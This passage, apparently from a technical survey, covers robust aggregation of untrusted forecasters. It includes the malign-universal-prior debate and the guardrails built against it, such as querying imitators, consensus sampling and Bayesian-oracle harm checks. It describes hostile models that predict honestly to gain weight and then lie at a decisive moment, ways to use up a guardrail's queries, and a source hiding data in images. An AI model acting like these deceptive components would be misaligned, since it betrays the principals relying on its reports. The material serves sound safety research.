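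These guarantees assume that experts want weight for its own sake. The hostile component will give up weight in round 101 to change one forecast. If honesty is the best way to gain weight, it is also the best way for the component to build influence over the first 100 rounds before making one false report.

### Why a prize for the best score rewards exaggeration

A prize for the best score rewards exaggeration and can also prevent the best forecaster from winning. Frongillo and colleagues imagine an event with an even chance of happening. Alice correctly reports a probability of 0.5, Bob reports 0.9 and Charlie reports 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win. She could win half the time by reporting 0 or 1 instead.

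Contestants do respond to this incentive. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, by modelling both the basketball games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searching for the entry most likely to finish in the prizes. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show that the best forecaster can have a reason to misreport no matter how many events there are, in this case by making forecasts more moderate. They also prove that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are uncertain enough about the events and about each other's ability.

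Witkowski and co-authors, in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best unless it chooses the winner partly by chance. A contest without chance has only finitely many possible results, while each forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so some false reports must do as well as honest ones. Their remedy is a lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster wins with probability

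1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

These probabilities always add up to 1. Forecasters cannot change each other's scores, so each does best by maximising their own expected score. In the earlier example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 and faces a rival who reports 0.9 gains by reporting 0.95 when the best score wins. In the lottery, that exaggeration lowers the forecaster's expected chance of winning from 50.5% to 49.4%.

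The lottery encourages honest forecasts but barely favours the better forecaster. For contests with many independent events, Witkowski and co-authors hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of events grows, though perhaps slowly. Frongillo and colleagues improved the guarantee and found that choosing the winner with Hedge requires fewer events but gives forecasters a reason to misreport slightly. Their formulas give the following figures for 100 forecasters, if the organiser wants a 95% chance that the winner's mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best.

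| Method | Honesty | Events that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | Assumed, not encouraged | 1,520 |
| One lottery per event, original proof | Exact | 17.6 million |
| One lottery per event, improved proof | Exact | 444,000 |
| Hedge | Within 0.01 of beliefs | 166,000 |

The proofs need this many events, but fewer may be enough in practice. Even so, the 2017 Kaggle contest had far fewer, with the equivalent of 2,278 events for 442 contestants.

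Forecasters exaggerate partly because their forecasts are scored against a yes-or-no outcome. *WOMAC* (2025) considers an idealised contest that compares forecasts with the true probability, and proves that honest reporting can be an equilibrium there under certain symmetry conditions. Alice would win that contest. Exaggeration can also help a principal who simply averages the reports. Witkowski and co-authors cite a model in which the average of strategically distorted forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones, although they note that better ways of combining forecasts can make use of honest forecasts.

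### Limiting influence to what a source has earned

The influence limiter scores each source by how much it improved the combined forecast. Resnick and Sami designed it for websites that recommend products or articles (*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*). Sellers have an incentive to submit false ratings there, and one person can create many accounts. A market in paid votes had already appeared on the news site Digg.

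Each source starts with a small allowance of c/n, where c is the total damage the principal will tolerate and n is the number of fake accounts an attacker might create. When a source submits a report, the algorithm calculates how much error the resulting change in the forecast could cause in the worst case. If this exceeds the source's allowance, the algorithm makes only part of the change. Once the outcome is known, the allowance rises by the amount the source reduced the error, or falls by the amount the source increased it. Each source can therefore do at most c/n of net damage, and n fake accounts together can do at most c.

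Suppose the principal measures error by quadratic loss and gives each source an initial allowance of 0.01. A new source correctly reports 1 in every round, and the forecast before each report is 0.5. The first report moves the forecast only to 0.51, because a larger move could add more than 0.01 to the loss. Because the report is correct, the source's allowance almost doubles. The next seven reports move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.52, 0.54, 0.57, 0.62, 0.71, 0.81 and 0.94, and the ninth can move it to 1.

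Most of an honest source's early information is wasted, but the waste is limited because the allowance grows by repeated doubling. An initial allowance ten times smaller would delay full influence by only three or four rounds. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest source is at most on the order of log(n/c), and that any equally robust system must lose about as much in the worst case. A robust system cannot tell a new expert from a lucky guesser until they have made many reports, so it must ignore everyone if an attacker can create unlimited accounts. A Bayesian mixture has a similar drawback, since a source that starts with a weight of c/n may add up to log(n/c) to the mixture's loss.

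Under the limiter, a hostile component that reports after the honest one and repeats its forecast earns nothing, because it doesn't change the combined forecast. In the Bayesian mixture, the same behaviour was enough to keep half the weight for 100 rounds.

The limiter measures only a report's immediate effect on the forecast. An attacker might submit a rating that does little direct harm but distorts how the algorithm processes later ratings, a problem Resnick and Sami left open. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) addresses the wider problem of learning from millions of untrusted users, where ordinary algorithms guarantee honest users almost nothing. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016) proposes a reputation system with a strong guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions.

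Resnick and Sami chose to limit total damage instead of damage to any one forecast, because this lets reliable sources gain influence. A hostile source that reported first and improved the forecast for 100 rounds would build up a large allowance, and could then use as much of that allowance as it needed in round 101.

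## The argument that a universal prior contains hostile hypotheses

In the examples so far, the hostile component was somebody with a stake who had joined the panel or opened an account. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior, a Bayesian mixture of every computer program that could produce the data, would contain hostile components even if nobody put them there. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, but *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains that theorists treat it as an ideal of prediction. A fault in the ideal might carry over to predictors that people can build.

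Most of the debate has taken place on the internet forum LessWrong. The forum's index *Malign Prior Arguments*, last updated in February 2026, lists ten posts, including one by Charlie Steiner and one by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. The debate is informal, and most of its numbers are guesses.

### How the prior weights programs

Ray Solomonoff proposed the prior in 1964. Choose a programming language that can express any computation, and write its programs as strings of bits. The universal prior gives a string x the probability

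M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

A program of L bits has weight 2^(−L), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin L times. The programs are usually defined so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

To predict the next bit after 0101, we compare M(01010) with M(01011). Suppose only two programs fit the data so far. One has 10 bits and prints 01 over and over, so its next bit is 0. The other has 14 bits and prints 0101 followed by 1s, so its next bit is 1. The first has 2^4 = 16 times the weight of the second, so the mixture gives 0 a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. Once the next bit is seen, the program that got it wrong drops out of the sum. If a 450-bit program generates the data, the log(1/w) bound limits the mixture's total logarithmic loss to at most 450 bits.

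Christiano's argument depends on two features of the prior. First, it doesn't penalize running time, so a short program keeps its full weight even if it needs a trillion years to print its first bit. Second, the shortest program for a task may do it indirectly. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), the standard exposition of the argument, illustrates this with an invented version of Python in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. The easiest way to write nearly any program in this language is to type a single command that runs a piece of text as ordinary Python, and put the real program in that text. Any safety feature that the invented language had and Python lacked would then be useless.

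### A universe inside a short program

In Christiano's example, an AI system records bits from a camera, predicts later bits with the universal prior and bases economically important decisions on the predictions. The direct way to predict the camera is to simulate the universe from its beginning, find the camera and print what it records. A program that does this may be shorter than one that simulates the Earth alone. Steiner points out that the Earth has about 10^51 electrons, so listing their states would take about 10^51 bits, while the laws of the whole universe might fit into a few hundred bits.

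Another program could print the same bits indirectly, by simulating a different universe with simple laws and printing whatever appears at one particular place there. Suppose intelligent beings evolve in that universe and realise somebody elsewhere might use such programs to make predictions. They could simulate our universe, find the camera and write its recordings at that place. The program would then predict the camera's recordings perfectly. When an important decision arose, the inhabitants could write a false continuation, chosen to make the AI system's owners do what the inhabitants want. The program would be a malign hypothesis, meaning one whose predictions are accurate in order to gain weight and then false where that serves an aim.

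Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then switch without the switch being written into it. The program contains only the laws of a universe and a rule for reading bits from it, and the inhabitants work out the strategy for themselves. Xu offers this as a reply to what seems a natural objection, that such a program must be longer than one that just predicts correctly.

To estimate how short such a program could be, Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, as a rough lower bound. Hobbyists who compete to write short programs have fitted the game into 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and 2 bytes for the rule that reads out a cell, which brings the total to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with the shortest version of the game. Xu's range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. The weak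 point is the starting pattern, because Xu offers the eight-by-eight square as a guess. A pattern of 12 cells can copy itself in a variant of the game, but copying is much simpler than intelligence.

### Why the inhabitants would bother

The inhabitants also need a motive, which Christiano says could be gaining influence over other universes. Few of them have to care about this, because if only one civilisation in a thousand would try it, the description grows by about 10 bits (2^10 is roughly 1,000). A civilisation could also choose at random whether to try, with a 1% chance of doing so, which adds about 7 bits.

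The attempt might take a great deal of computing power, since the inhabitants would have to simulate other universes in detail, and they could use that power for things they value at home. Xu thinks some universes would have computing power to spare, and that one large effort could influence many targets. Rival civilisations might also push the same decision in opposite directions. Xu replies that one simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior, and that a hundred equal rivals could each act with a 1% chance, so they would rarely interfere with each other.

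Another objection in Xu's article is harder to answer. If people who understand the argument refuse to base decisions on the universal prior, and beings in other universes reason in the same way, then nobody uses the prior and there is nothing to gain by corrupting it. The manipulators need victims who are advanced enough to use the prior but who either have missed the argument or cannot coordinate to avoid the prior.

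### Whether they could find the output

The inhabitants must write their message where the program will read it, and Michael Cohen doubts that they could know where that is. In the formal model, the simulated universe occupies the machine's working memory and the output goes to a separate tape. Nothing written to that tape affects the working memory, so the inhabitants never see evidence about which events in their world produce a 0 or a 1.

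Cohen and Christiano argued about this in the comments on *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Cohen's critique of the original post. Cohen considers a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which can be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". Inhabitants who knew everything else about the machine would still face 3^80 possibilities, so a blind guess would carry a penalty of about 127 bits.

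Christiano answers that the inhabitants can send the message through many rules at once, ignoring those they could never influence, so they don't need to guess the right one. For example, they could arrange matter in star-sized clumps, stage physical events of unprecedented energy or build a quadrillion cameras. The direct program faces the same difficulty, because it needs a rule that reads exactly the bits of one ordinary camera, built by people who knew nothing about the machine. Christiano thinks such a rule is far more complicated than one that picks out something a civilisation has deliberately made conspicuous.

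This reply considerably weakens Cohen's objection, because only the difference in length between the two programs matters, and a difficulty they share gives neither an advantage. But the reply depends on a judgement about which output rules are short, and neither side calculated that for any actual machine.

### Counting the bits

For each bit that one program is shorter than another, its relative weight doubles. The following example uses invented figures to show how the comparison works.

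| Part of the description | Direct program | Manipulators' program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions of a universe | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Finding this camera among all physical objects | 150 | – |
| An output place that the inhabitants can control | – | 50 |
| Inhabitants who decide to try | – | 20 |
| Choosing this camera among targets worth influencing | – | 60 |
| Total | 450 | 430 |

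The manipulators' program is 20 bits shorter, so it has 2^20 (about a million) times the weight of the other program. As long as both programs print the same bits, more data cannot change this ratio, just as 100 rounds of agreement left the honest and hostile components with equal weights.

The manipulators' advantage is in locating the camera, which takes them 60 bits instead of 150. The direct program must single out one camera among stars, rocks and dust clouds, while the manipulators only care about places where somebody uses the prior to make a decision. In Xu's rough estimate, they can concentrate on users whose programming language makes the manipulators' own universe short to describe, perhaps one universe in a million or a billion. Perhaps one in 1,000 of those users' decisions is important. Concentrating on so few targets gives each one more weight and saves 30 to 40 bits.

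Cohen replies that an honest program could make the same saving. It could look directly for places where somebody uses the prior for an important decision and predict what happens there, without any inhabitants who might later lie. Christiano thinks this program would be longer, because it must contain a description of the prior, and even a simple interpreter for a programming language is much more complicated than the simplest universes. Cohen's best guesses total 96 bits for the manipulators and 30 for the honest program, which would give the honest program 2^66 times as much weight. But the ranges around these guesses overlap, running from 47 to 277 bits for the manipulators and from 18 to 100 for the honest program.

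Others think the malign hypotheses have the advantage. Steiner expects that singling out one observer takes far more bits than stating the laws of physics, and Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher who reviewed Xu's article, calls the malign hypotheses' advantage astronomical. The guesses differ by more than 60 bits, and an error of just 20 bits changes the relative weight of the two programs by a factor of a million, so we can't tell from these guesses which program has more weight. We therefore can't rely on simplicity alone to favor the direct program.

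### An observer who could be anywhere

Cole Wyeth at first rejected the argument for a different reason. Wyeth held that if the best available reasoning implies we may be living in a simulation, a predictor that takes this possibility seriously is reasoning well and has not been attacked. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth withdraws this objection after conversations with several researchers, particularly Sam Eisenstat.

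Wyeth's view changed because the universal prior gives no preference to data collected by a thinking being or a computer. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so its data come from a place where something can make predictions. The prior doesn't take this into account. It treats data from the inside of a star no differently, so the direct program needs extra bits to specify that its data come from a robot's sensors. Manipulators who target only decision-makers need no extra bits for much of this information. Their advantage therefore depends partly on a mistaken assumption in the prior, which the victim would have good reason to object to.

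Wyeth calls the victims' universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria. Wyeth quotes a reply from Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, who assumes that both have the same laws of physics. The two descriptions then have matching parts:

- Predictoria: the laws, its starting conditions, and directions to the planet
- a simulation in Adversaria: the laws, Adversaria's starting conditions, and directions to the simulation

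Dai expects these to be about equally long, because Adversaria's technology and schemes develop out of its starting conditions and don't need to be described separately. If so, a trillion simulations run by Adversaria would together far outweigh the real Predictoria. Adversaria could also stop each simulation soon after interfering with it and start a new one from an untouched copy, so Adversaria's weight wouldn't decline over time.

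The number of simulations strengthens the argument less than this suggests. As a reply under Wyeth's post points out, singling out one simulation among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the factor of a trillion. The simulations get more weight than real planets only if they occupy more of the places that short directions can reach.

Wyeth adds that the manipulators' hypothesis must specify when they will interfere. Fewer than 2^20 moments (about a million) have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so moments with short descriptions become rarer as time goes on. Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody will interfere, but this could take many years, and fear of interference might affect important decisions until then.

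Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but it holds only if many conditions are met. Adversaria must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early in its history, and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants must care about other mathematical universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and they may have to coordinate with rivals they can hardly model. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, and its predictor must be able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

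### The same argument without the prior

David Matolcsi thinks that the prior is a distraction. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), humanity must decide whether to fight an alien civilisation or accept its territorial demands. It asks a superintelligent predictor how likely the President is to approve of each choice ten years later. By ordinary calculations, war is the better choice. But the predictor concludes that for every real decision like this one there may be millions of simulations that take little compute, run by civilisations that hope to influence real predictors. It estimates that most such civilisations have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and that they would show it an approving President only if it recommended surrender. It therefore predicts that the President will approve of surrender.

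The manipulation here depends on the number of simulations, not on the lengths of programs. According to Matolcsi, the universal prior becomes useful only if the universe is infinite. Counting then no longer works, and one needs another way to weight the places where the predictor might be.

Matolcsi mainly argues that the humans asked for the wrong quantity. A decision matters far more in the real world, where it affects a large part of the universe, than in a small simulation that somebody will soon switch off. Suppose the predictor gives the real world a probability of one in 1,000, but the decision affects a million times as much there. The real world then accounts for about 1,000 times as much of the expected effect as the simulation does. Somebody who weighted outcomes by their importance would choose war, even if they agreed that they were probably in a simulation.

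This moves the fault from the beliefs to the way people use them. It also shows how much the argument depends on a principal who acts on probabilities alone. But the remedy requires the predictor to know how much each outcome matters to its users, which is much harder to specify than a probability. Other participants in a discussion of an earlier version of the problem pointed out that if an AI system has to learn its users' values from data, manipulators could corrupt those data too. Matolcsi doubts that any of this matters in the near future, because truthful predictors are hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

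### Predicting somebody who uses an uncomputable prior

nostalgebraist's doubt concerns a step that most versions of the argument pass over quickly. The manipulators are supposed to search other universes for people who use the universal prior. But the manipulators live inside a computer program, and no program can compute the universal prior, so they cannot simulate anybody who uses it.

The manipulators could simulate people who use a practical approximation of the universal prior, and so predict how they will use it. However, anyone who designs a practical method will favour programs that give answers quickly. A program that simulates a whole universe before it outputs anything useful is very slow, so it would have almost no weight in the approximation. On this view, the manipulators can influence only the universal prior itself, and they can't predict how people will use that.

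One reply compares the manipulators to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and exploit this, without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist isn't satisfied, because the manipulators must approximate a user whose predictor is approximating them in turn, and the errors may grow at each level of this nesting. Christiano has worked on mathematical tools for such self-reference, but the participants did not agree on a model that would show whether a message survives all the levels. This leaves a gap in the argument but doesn't prove that it fails.

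Steiner set out to show that the prior wasn't malign and ended up concluding that it was. Steiner imagines someone who finds a device that computes the universal prior. The manipulators can simulate that person's universe up to the moment someone first consults the device. If only one person ever consults it, that person is easy to single out, and the device is untrustworthy. If everyone consults it about everything, the manipulators need as much information to single out one user as the direct program does, and the answers are probably safe. The danger is therefore greatest for a rare and important question. But Steiner thinks the result is mostly a curiosity, because nobody has such a device, and practical methods give no weight to programs they can't run.

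### Whether the error bound helps

In a review of Xu's article, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the universal prior's guarantee rules out lasting manipulation. With enough data, the mixture predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. Hostile inhabitants who lie lose weight in the mixture, so they can't manipulate its predictions for long. The guarantee fails when the world contains the predictor or reacts to its predictions, because such a world is no longer computable. Wentworth concludes that the manipulation depends on those conditions, and expects it to disappear once researchers know how to handle predictors that are part of the world they predict.

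Christiano replies that manipulators need only wait for an important decision on which the principal gets no feedback, or gets it too late to recover. In the invented example above, the mixture gives the manipulators' false bit a probability of about 0.999999. When the true bit arrives, the mixture loses 20 bits and the manipulators' program is eliminated. The direct program is 450 bits long, so the bound allows up to 22 such failures, each caused by a different malign program, and doesn't restrict when they happen. A single failure may be enough to do the damage, as in round 101 of the earlier example.

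The same dispute arose under Wyeth's post. One participant relied on the bound on total error over all data. Another replied that a predictor with its own aims could stay well within that bound and still choose when to make each false prediction, and offered about $400 for an explanation of how the bound could exclude such predictors. The arithmetic supports the second participant, but the bound does protect a principal who makes many small decisions and can absorb a few errors. Christiano agrees that the problem is unimportant for anyone who gets feedback on every important decision and has time to recover.

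### Limits on length and running time

The first participant in that exchange prefers a version of the prior that a computer could in principle run. It includes only programs up to some length N that finish within T steps, and it weights them equally. A similar error bound holds, but only relative to predictors within those limits.

A strict time limit excludes programs that simulate a universe and wait for civilisations to evolve. It also excludes the direct program, which would take far too long to simulate our own universe. The remaining programs are faster predictors that use shortcuts, as scientists do when they forecast the weather without tracking every molecule. The participants disagreed about whether this is reassuring. One wanted only a computable predictor that works well. The other pointed out that a brute-force search would choose these programs for their accuracy alone, so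 nothing guarantees that they lack goals or behave well in new situations.

The speed prior uses a gentler penalty, adding the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, so a program that runs a million times as long as another is penalized by 20 extra bits. If manipulators had to simulate a billion universes the size of ours, their penalty would be about 30 bits larger than that of a program that simulated only one. This could reverse an advantage of 20 or 30 bits but not one of several hundred. Xu also passes on a point from Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, that a fast program can contain slower parts. If finding an efficient method takes longer than using a wasteful one, the fastest program overall may use the wasteful one, and a hostile part could use the wasted time.

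People who use different programming languages start with different universal priors. The usual response to this objection is that their predictions converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that computable approximations don't always converge, so one can't rely on convergence and also defend the prior by pointing to its approximations. For the malign prior argument, this means that in practical versions the choice of language, which can favour one set of manipulators over another, may continue to matter however much data the principal collects.

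Xu suggests using the choice of language as a defence. The principal could let the language depend on precise details of history that would take a great deal of computation to simulate. Manipulators who can't predict the language can't tell whether it favours their universe, and they lose the 20 to 30 bits they gained by concentrating on favourable users. The defence fails if some universes can simulate history with little computation, or if civilisations in different universes can coordinate.

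Kosoy doubts that limits on computation solve the problem, because a powerful predictor doesn't have to simulate the manipulators. Like the predictor in Matolcsi's story, it could reason in general terms about which civilisations are likely to exist and what they would want. As a remedy, Kosoy favours stating hypotheses in terms of the world's laws instead of one observer's data, so that the true hypothesis no longer needs extra bits to locate the observer. Malign hypotheses would still exist, but a principal could guard against them by requiring very high confidence before acting. Christiano replied that such a threshold stops working once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the weight, which requires an advantage of only 30 bits.

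## Acting only where the trusted components agree

Kosoy's confidence threshold applies to a weighted average of all the hypotheses. Another kind of rule uses weights only to decide which components to trust. The agent then acts only on what all of those components accept, and otherwise abstains or asks somebody it trusts.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, worked out a detailed version. Their program, the imitator, learns to act as a particular person, the demonstrator, would. At any step it can hand the choice to the demonstrator. Unlike the learners in earlier theoretical work on imitation, it cannot start again after a mistake.

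### The lowest probability among the retained models

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator updates the weights as a Bayesian mixture does. It then ranks the models by weight and retains each one that satisfies

model's weight ≥ α × (model's weight + weights of all models ranked above it),

where α is a small number that the programmers choose. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any retained model gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability of a query, in which the demonstrator chooses instead.

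Suppose the software company uses an imitator to make its release manager's daily decisions, with α = 0.01. Model A is correct, model B is honest but slightly wrong, and model C is hostile. C copies A until the day cancelling the product would serve C's aim.

| Probabilities on that day | Weight | Release | Delay | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (correct) | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model B (honest) | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
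| Model C (hostile) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.705 | 0.095 | 0.20 |
| Lowest | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An imitator that followed the weighted average would cancel the product with probability 0.2. Under the cautious rule, all three lowest probabilities are 0, so the imitator is certain to ask the manager. If the manager chooses to release, C has caused one query but no cancellation, and its weight falls to zero because it gave release a probability of 0.

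On an ordinary day, C agrees with A, and the lowest probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0. The imitator then queries with probability 0.05, entirely because of the honest disagreement between A and B.

### The bounds and what they assume

The protection depends on the correct model being on the list and staying among the retained models. When this holds, the lowest probability that any retained model gives an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's own probability of taking it. With probability θ, the demonstrator is queried and chooses the action. The total chance of any action is therefore at most (1 + θ) times what it would be if the demonstrator always chose.

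These factors multiply over many steps. If the query probabilities always add up to at most 5, the product is at most e⁵, or about 148. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator then has at most about a 1 in 6,700 chance under the imitator. This bound also requires that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the correct model is always retained with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. In the example, w is 0.5 and this probability is at least 98%. They also limit the queries:

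expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

The cube arises because the imitator learns only when it queries. If it saw the demonstrator's choice at every step, the squared disagreement among retained models would add up to a finite total. Learning only from queries brings in another factor of θ. Under the bound, queries can continue forever, but they must become rarer. For example, θ could fall as 1/√t, giving about 2,000 queries in the first million steps.

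These bounds are very weak practical guarantees. In the three-model example the limit is 180 million, which rules out querying at every step only after 180 million steps. The researchers' general bound on unwanted events is weaker still. Over 1,000 steps, it limits an event's probability only if the demonstrator would cause the event with a probability below about 10^−24,500.

The imitator made far fewer queries in their simulation than the theoretical limit. It learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, choosing among 531,441 possible models of the agent it was imitating. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator made an average of 487 queries and no client quit. The theoretical limit was about 2 × 10⁵⁰ queries if the models started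 with equal weights. But the list of models contained the correct one and no hostile ones, so the simulation tested how quickly the imitator learns, not how well it resists attack.

### When the correct model is missing

Cohen and colleagues say that a main weakness is the need for a correct model, since any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong. They suggest that a close approximation might be enough, but they don't prove it. In the example, B alone would have prevented the cancellation, because B also assigns it zero probability.

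The correct model can also be on the list but have too little weight. Suppose C has a weight of 0.95, A has 0.04 and B has 0.01. With α = 0.1, the imitator retains only C, so it cancels the product. With α = 0.01, it retains all three and asks the manager. The programmers must therefore set α well below the correct model's weight, which they don't know.

This matters if the list of models resembles the universal prior. In the invented camera example, the manipulators' program had about a million times the weight of the direct one. Retaining the direct program would require an α below about one in a million. Lowering α from 0.01 to that level multiplies the query bound by 10¹².

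### Using up the queries

The imitator needs only one query to rule out a single hostile model, but there may be many of them. Paul Christiano raised this problem in the comments on Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Suppose there are 1,024 models and one is correct. If half of the remaining models are wrong at each query, the imitator finds the correct one after ten queries. If each hostile model makes its false prediction on a different day, the imitator may need 1,023.

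Cohen doubted that hostile models would spread themselves out like this, because some days matter more than others and a model gains nothing for itself by giving up an important day to help exhaust the demonstrator. Christiano replied that a false prediction on a crowded day is useless if the imitator is almost certain to query, so a competent model would prefer a less important day with a better chance of success. Cohen compared the models to firms that compete until none makes a profit. Christiano thought the comparison failed because firms in the models' position could sell in another country. Neither formalized the competition, so the argument does not establish how many queries an imitator would need.

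Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule for choosing between two actions when every model makes definite predictions. It assumes that the hostile models have a total weight of at most ε and the correct model has a weight of at least δ. The imitator acts only if the models favouring one action outweigh the others by more than ε, so the hostile models cannot have decided the result. Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries in that case, but thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the method unworkable. Cohen's best guess was that honest models are simpler than hostile ones, and he and Christiano disagreed about this much as they did about the universal prior.

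Honest models can also use up queries when they disagree. Every model in the restaurant simulation was honest, but after 1,000 steps the retained models gave one possible recommendation probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator had to use the lowest.

A query can also cause harm. The demonstrator may be unavailable, and Christiano worried that many AI systems might stop and wait at the same time. A rule that pauses the release whenever anyone objects would let the engineer who wants the product to ship late delay it by objecting.

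Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that some conditions are unavoidable. They measure success by the chance of never causing a catastrophe. A learner with a 99.9% chance of avoiding one at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, even though its average error is tiny. They prove that, in the worst case, a learner is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking its mentor for help.

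Both the rate of queries and the added risk can approach zero if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn. The method needs no prior weights, but assumes instead that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same idea to agents whose actions change their later situations. The agent acts in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

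### Requiring less than unanimity

A principal can remove the single hostile member's veto by requiring less agreement. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, do this for models that generate text or images. The principal has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a model at random and draw a response from it.
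2. Ask every model how probable that response was.
3. Accept the response with probability (average of the s lowest probabilities) ÷ (average of all k).
4. If it is rejected, try again, and abstain after R rejections.

With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm returns each response with the lowest probability that any model gives it, as in the imitation rule. With s = 2, the averages of the two lowest probabilities in the release example are 0.425 for releasing, 0.05 for delaying and 0 for cancelling. The algorithm abstains with probability 0.525 after one round and 0.04 after five, and it never cancels. C alone can no longer block a response. But if B were hostile too and gave the same answer as C, the algorithm could accept only cancelling, whereas with s = 1 it would still abstain.

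For any set of harmful responses, the algorithm's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The principal doesn't have to recognise a harmful response, which is useful when the harm is a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. Kalai and colleagues tested this case with 30 prompts and three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling gave no unsafe pictures, and it abstained in 37% of cases with one round and in none with four. The hostile source was easy to catch because it assigned its own pictures a probability of 1, so the test is weak evidence of how well the algorithm handles subtler attacks.

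The larger difficulty is that honest language models may assign very different probabilities to the same long answer. Even when they agree on the substance, they can word it so differently that the algorithm nearly always abstains. Their probabilities overlap more easily on yes-or-no decisions and other short answers.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. After R rejections, it shortlists the rejected responses that came closest to acceptance, then picks the one whose k − s largest probabilities have the highest sum. The paper reports better robustness and usefulness in experiments. But its safety bound includes the chance of reaching this last stage, which is small only if the models overlap enough. The last stage can also favour an attacker. In the release example with s = 2 and R = 2, if the rejected responses are "release" and "cancel",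 it picks "cancel", because C's probability of 1 for "cancel" exceeds A's 0.90 for "release".

### Taking the most pessimistic plausible forecast of harm

The same approach can check actions that another system proposes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the same formula to choose which theories of the world to retain. A guardrail then blocks an action if its probability of harm exceeds a limit under at least one retained theory.

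Suppose the correct theory has a weight of 0.05 and gives an action a 90% chance of causing harm, while all the others give it 1%. The weighted average is about 5%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action if it used the average but block it if it used the highest estimate. With the highest estimate, a hostile theory can block a safe action by exaggerating the danger, but it cannot hide a danger that the correct theory predicts.

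If the correct theory starts with weight w and α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest figure is never below the true probability of harm for any action. With w = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.0005. The proof relies on the fact that the inverse of the correct theory's weight does not rise on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. The researchers also prove that, for independent observations from an unchanging source, it is enough to check the one theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm once sufficient data have arrived. The theorem gives no bound on how much data that takes.

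Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten actions and an unusually high reward caused an explosion. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The test shows no clear practical advantage for the more cautious rule, even in a game where the list of theories included the correct one.

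The agent proposing the actions might also find and exploit errors in a learned guardrail's harm estimates. The researchers list this among their open problems, along with finding the most pessimistic theory quickly enough and limiting excessive caution.

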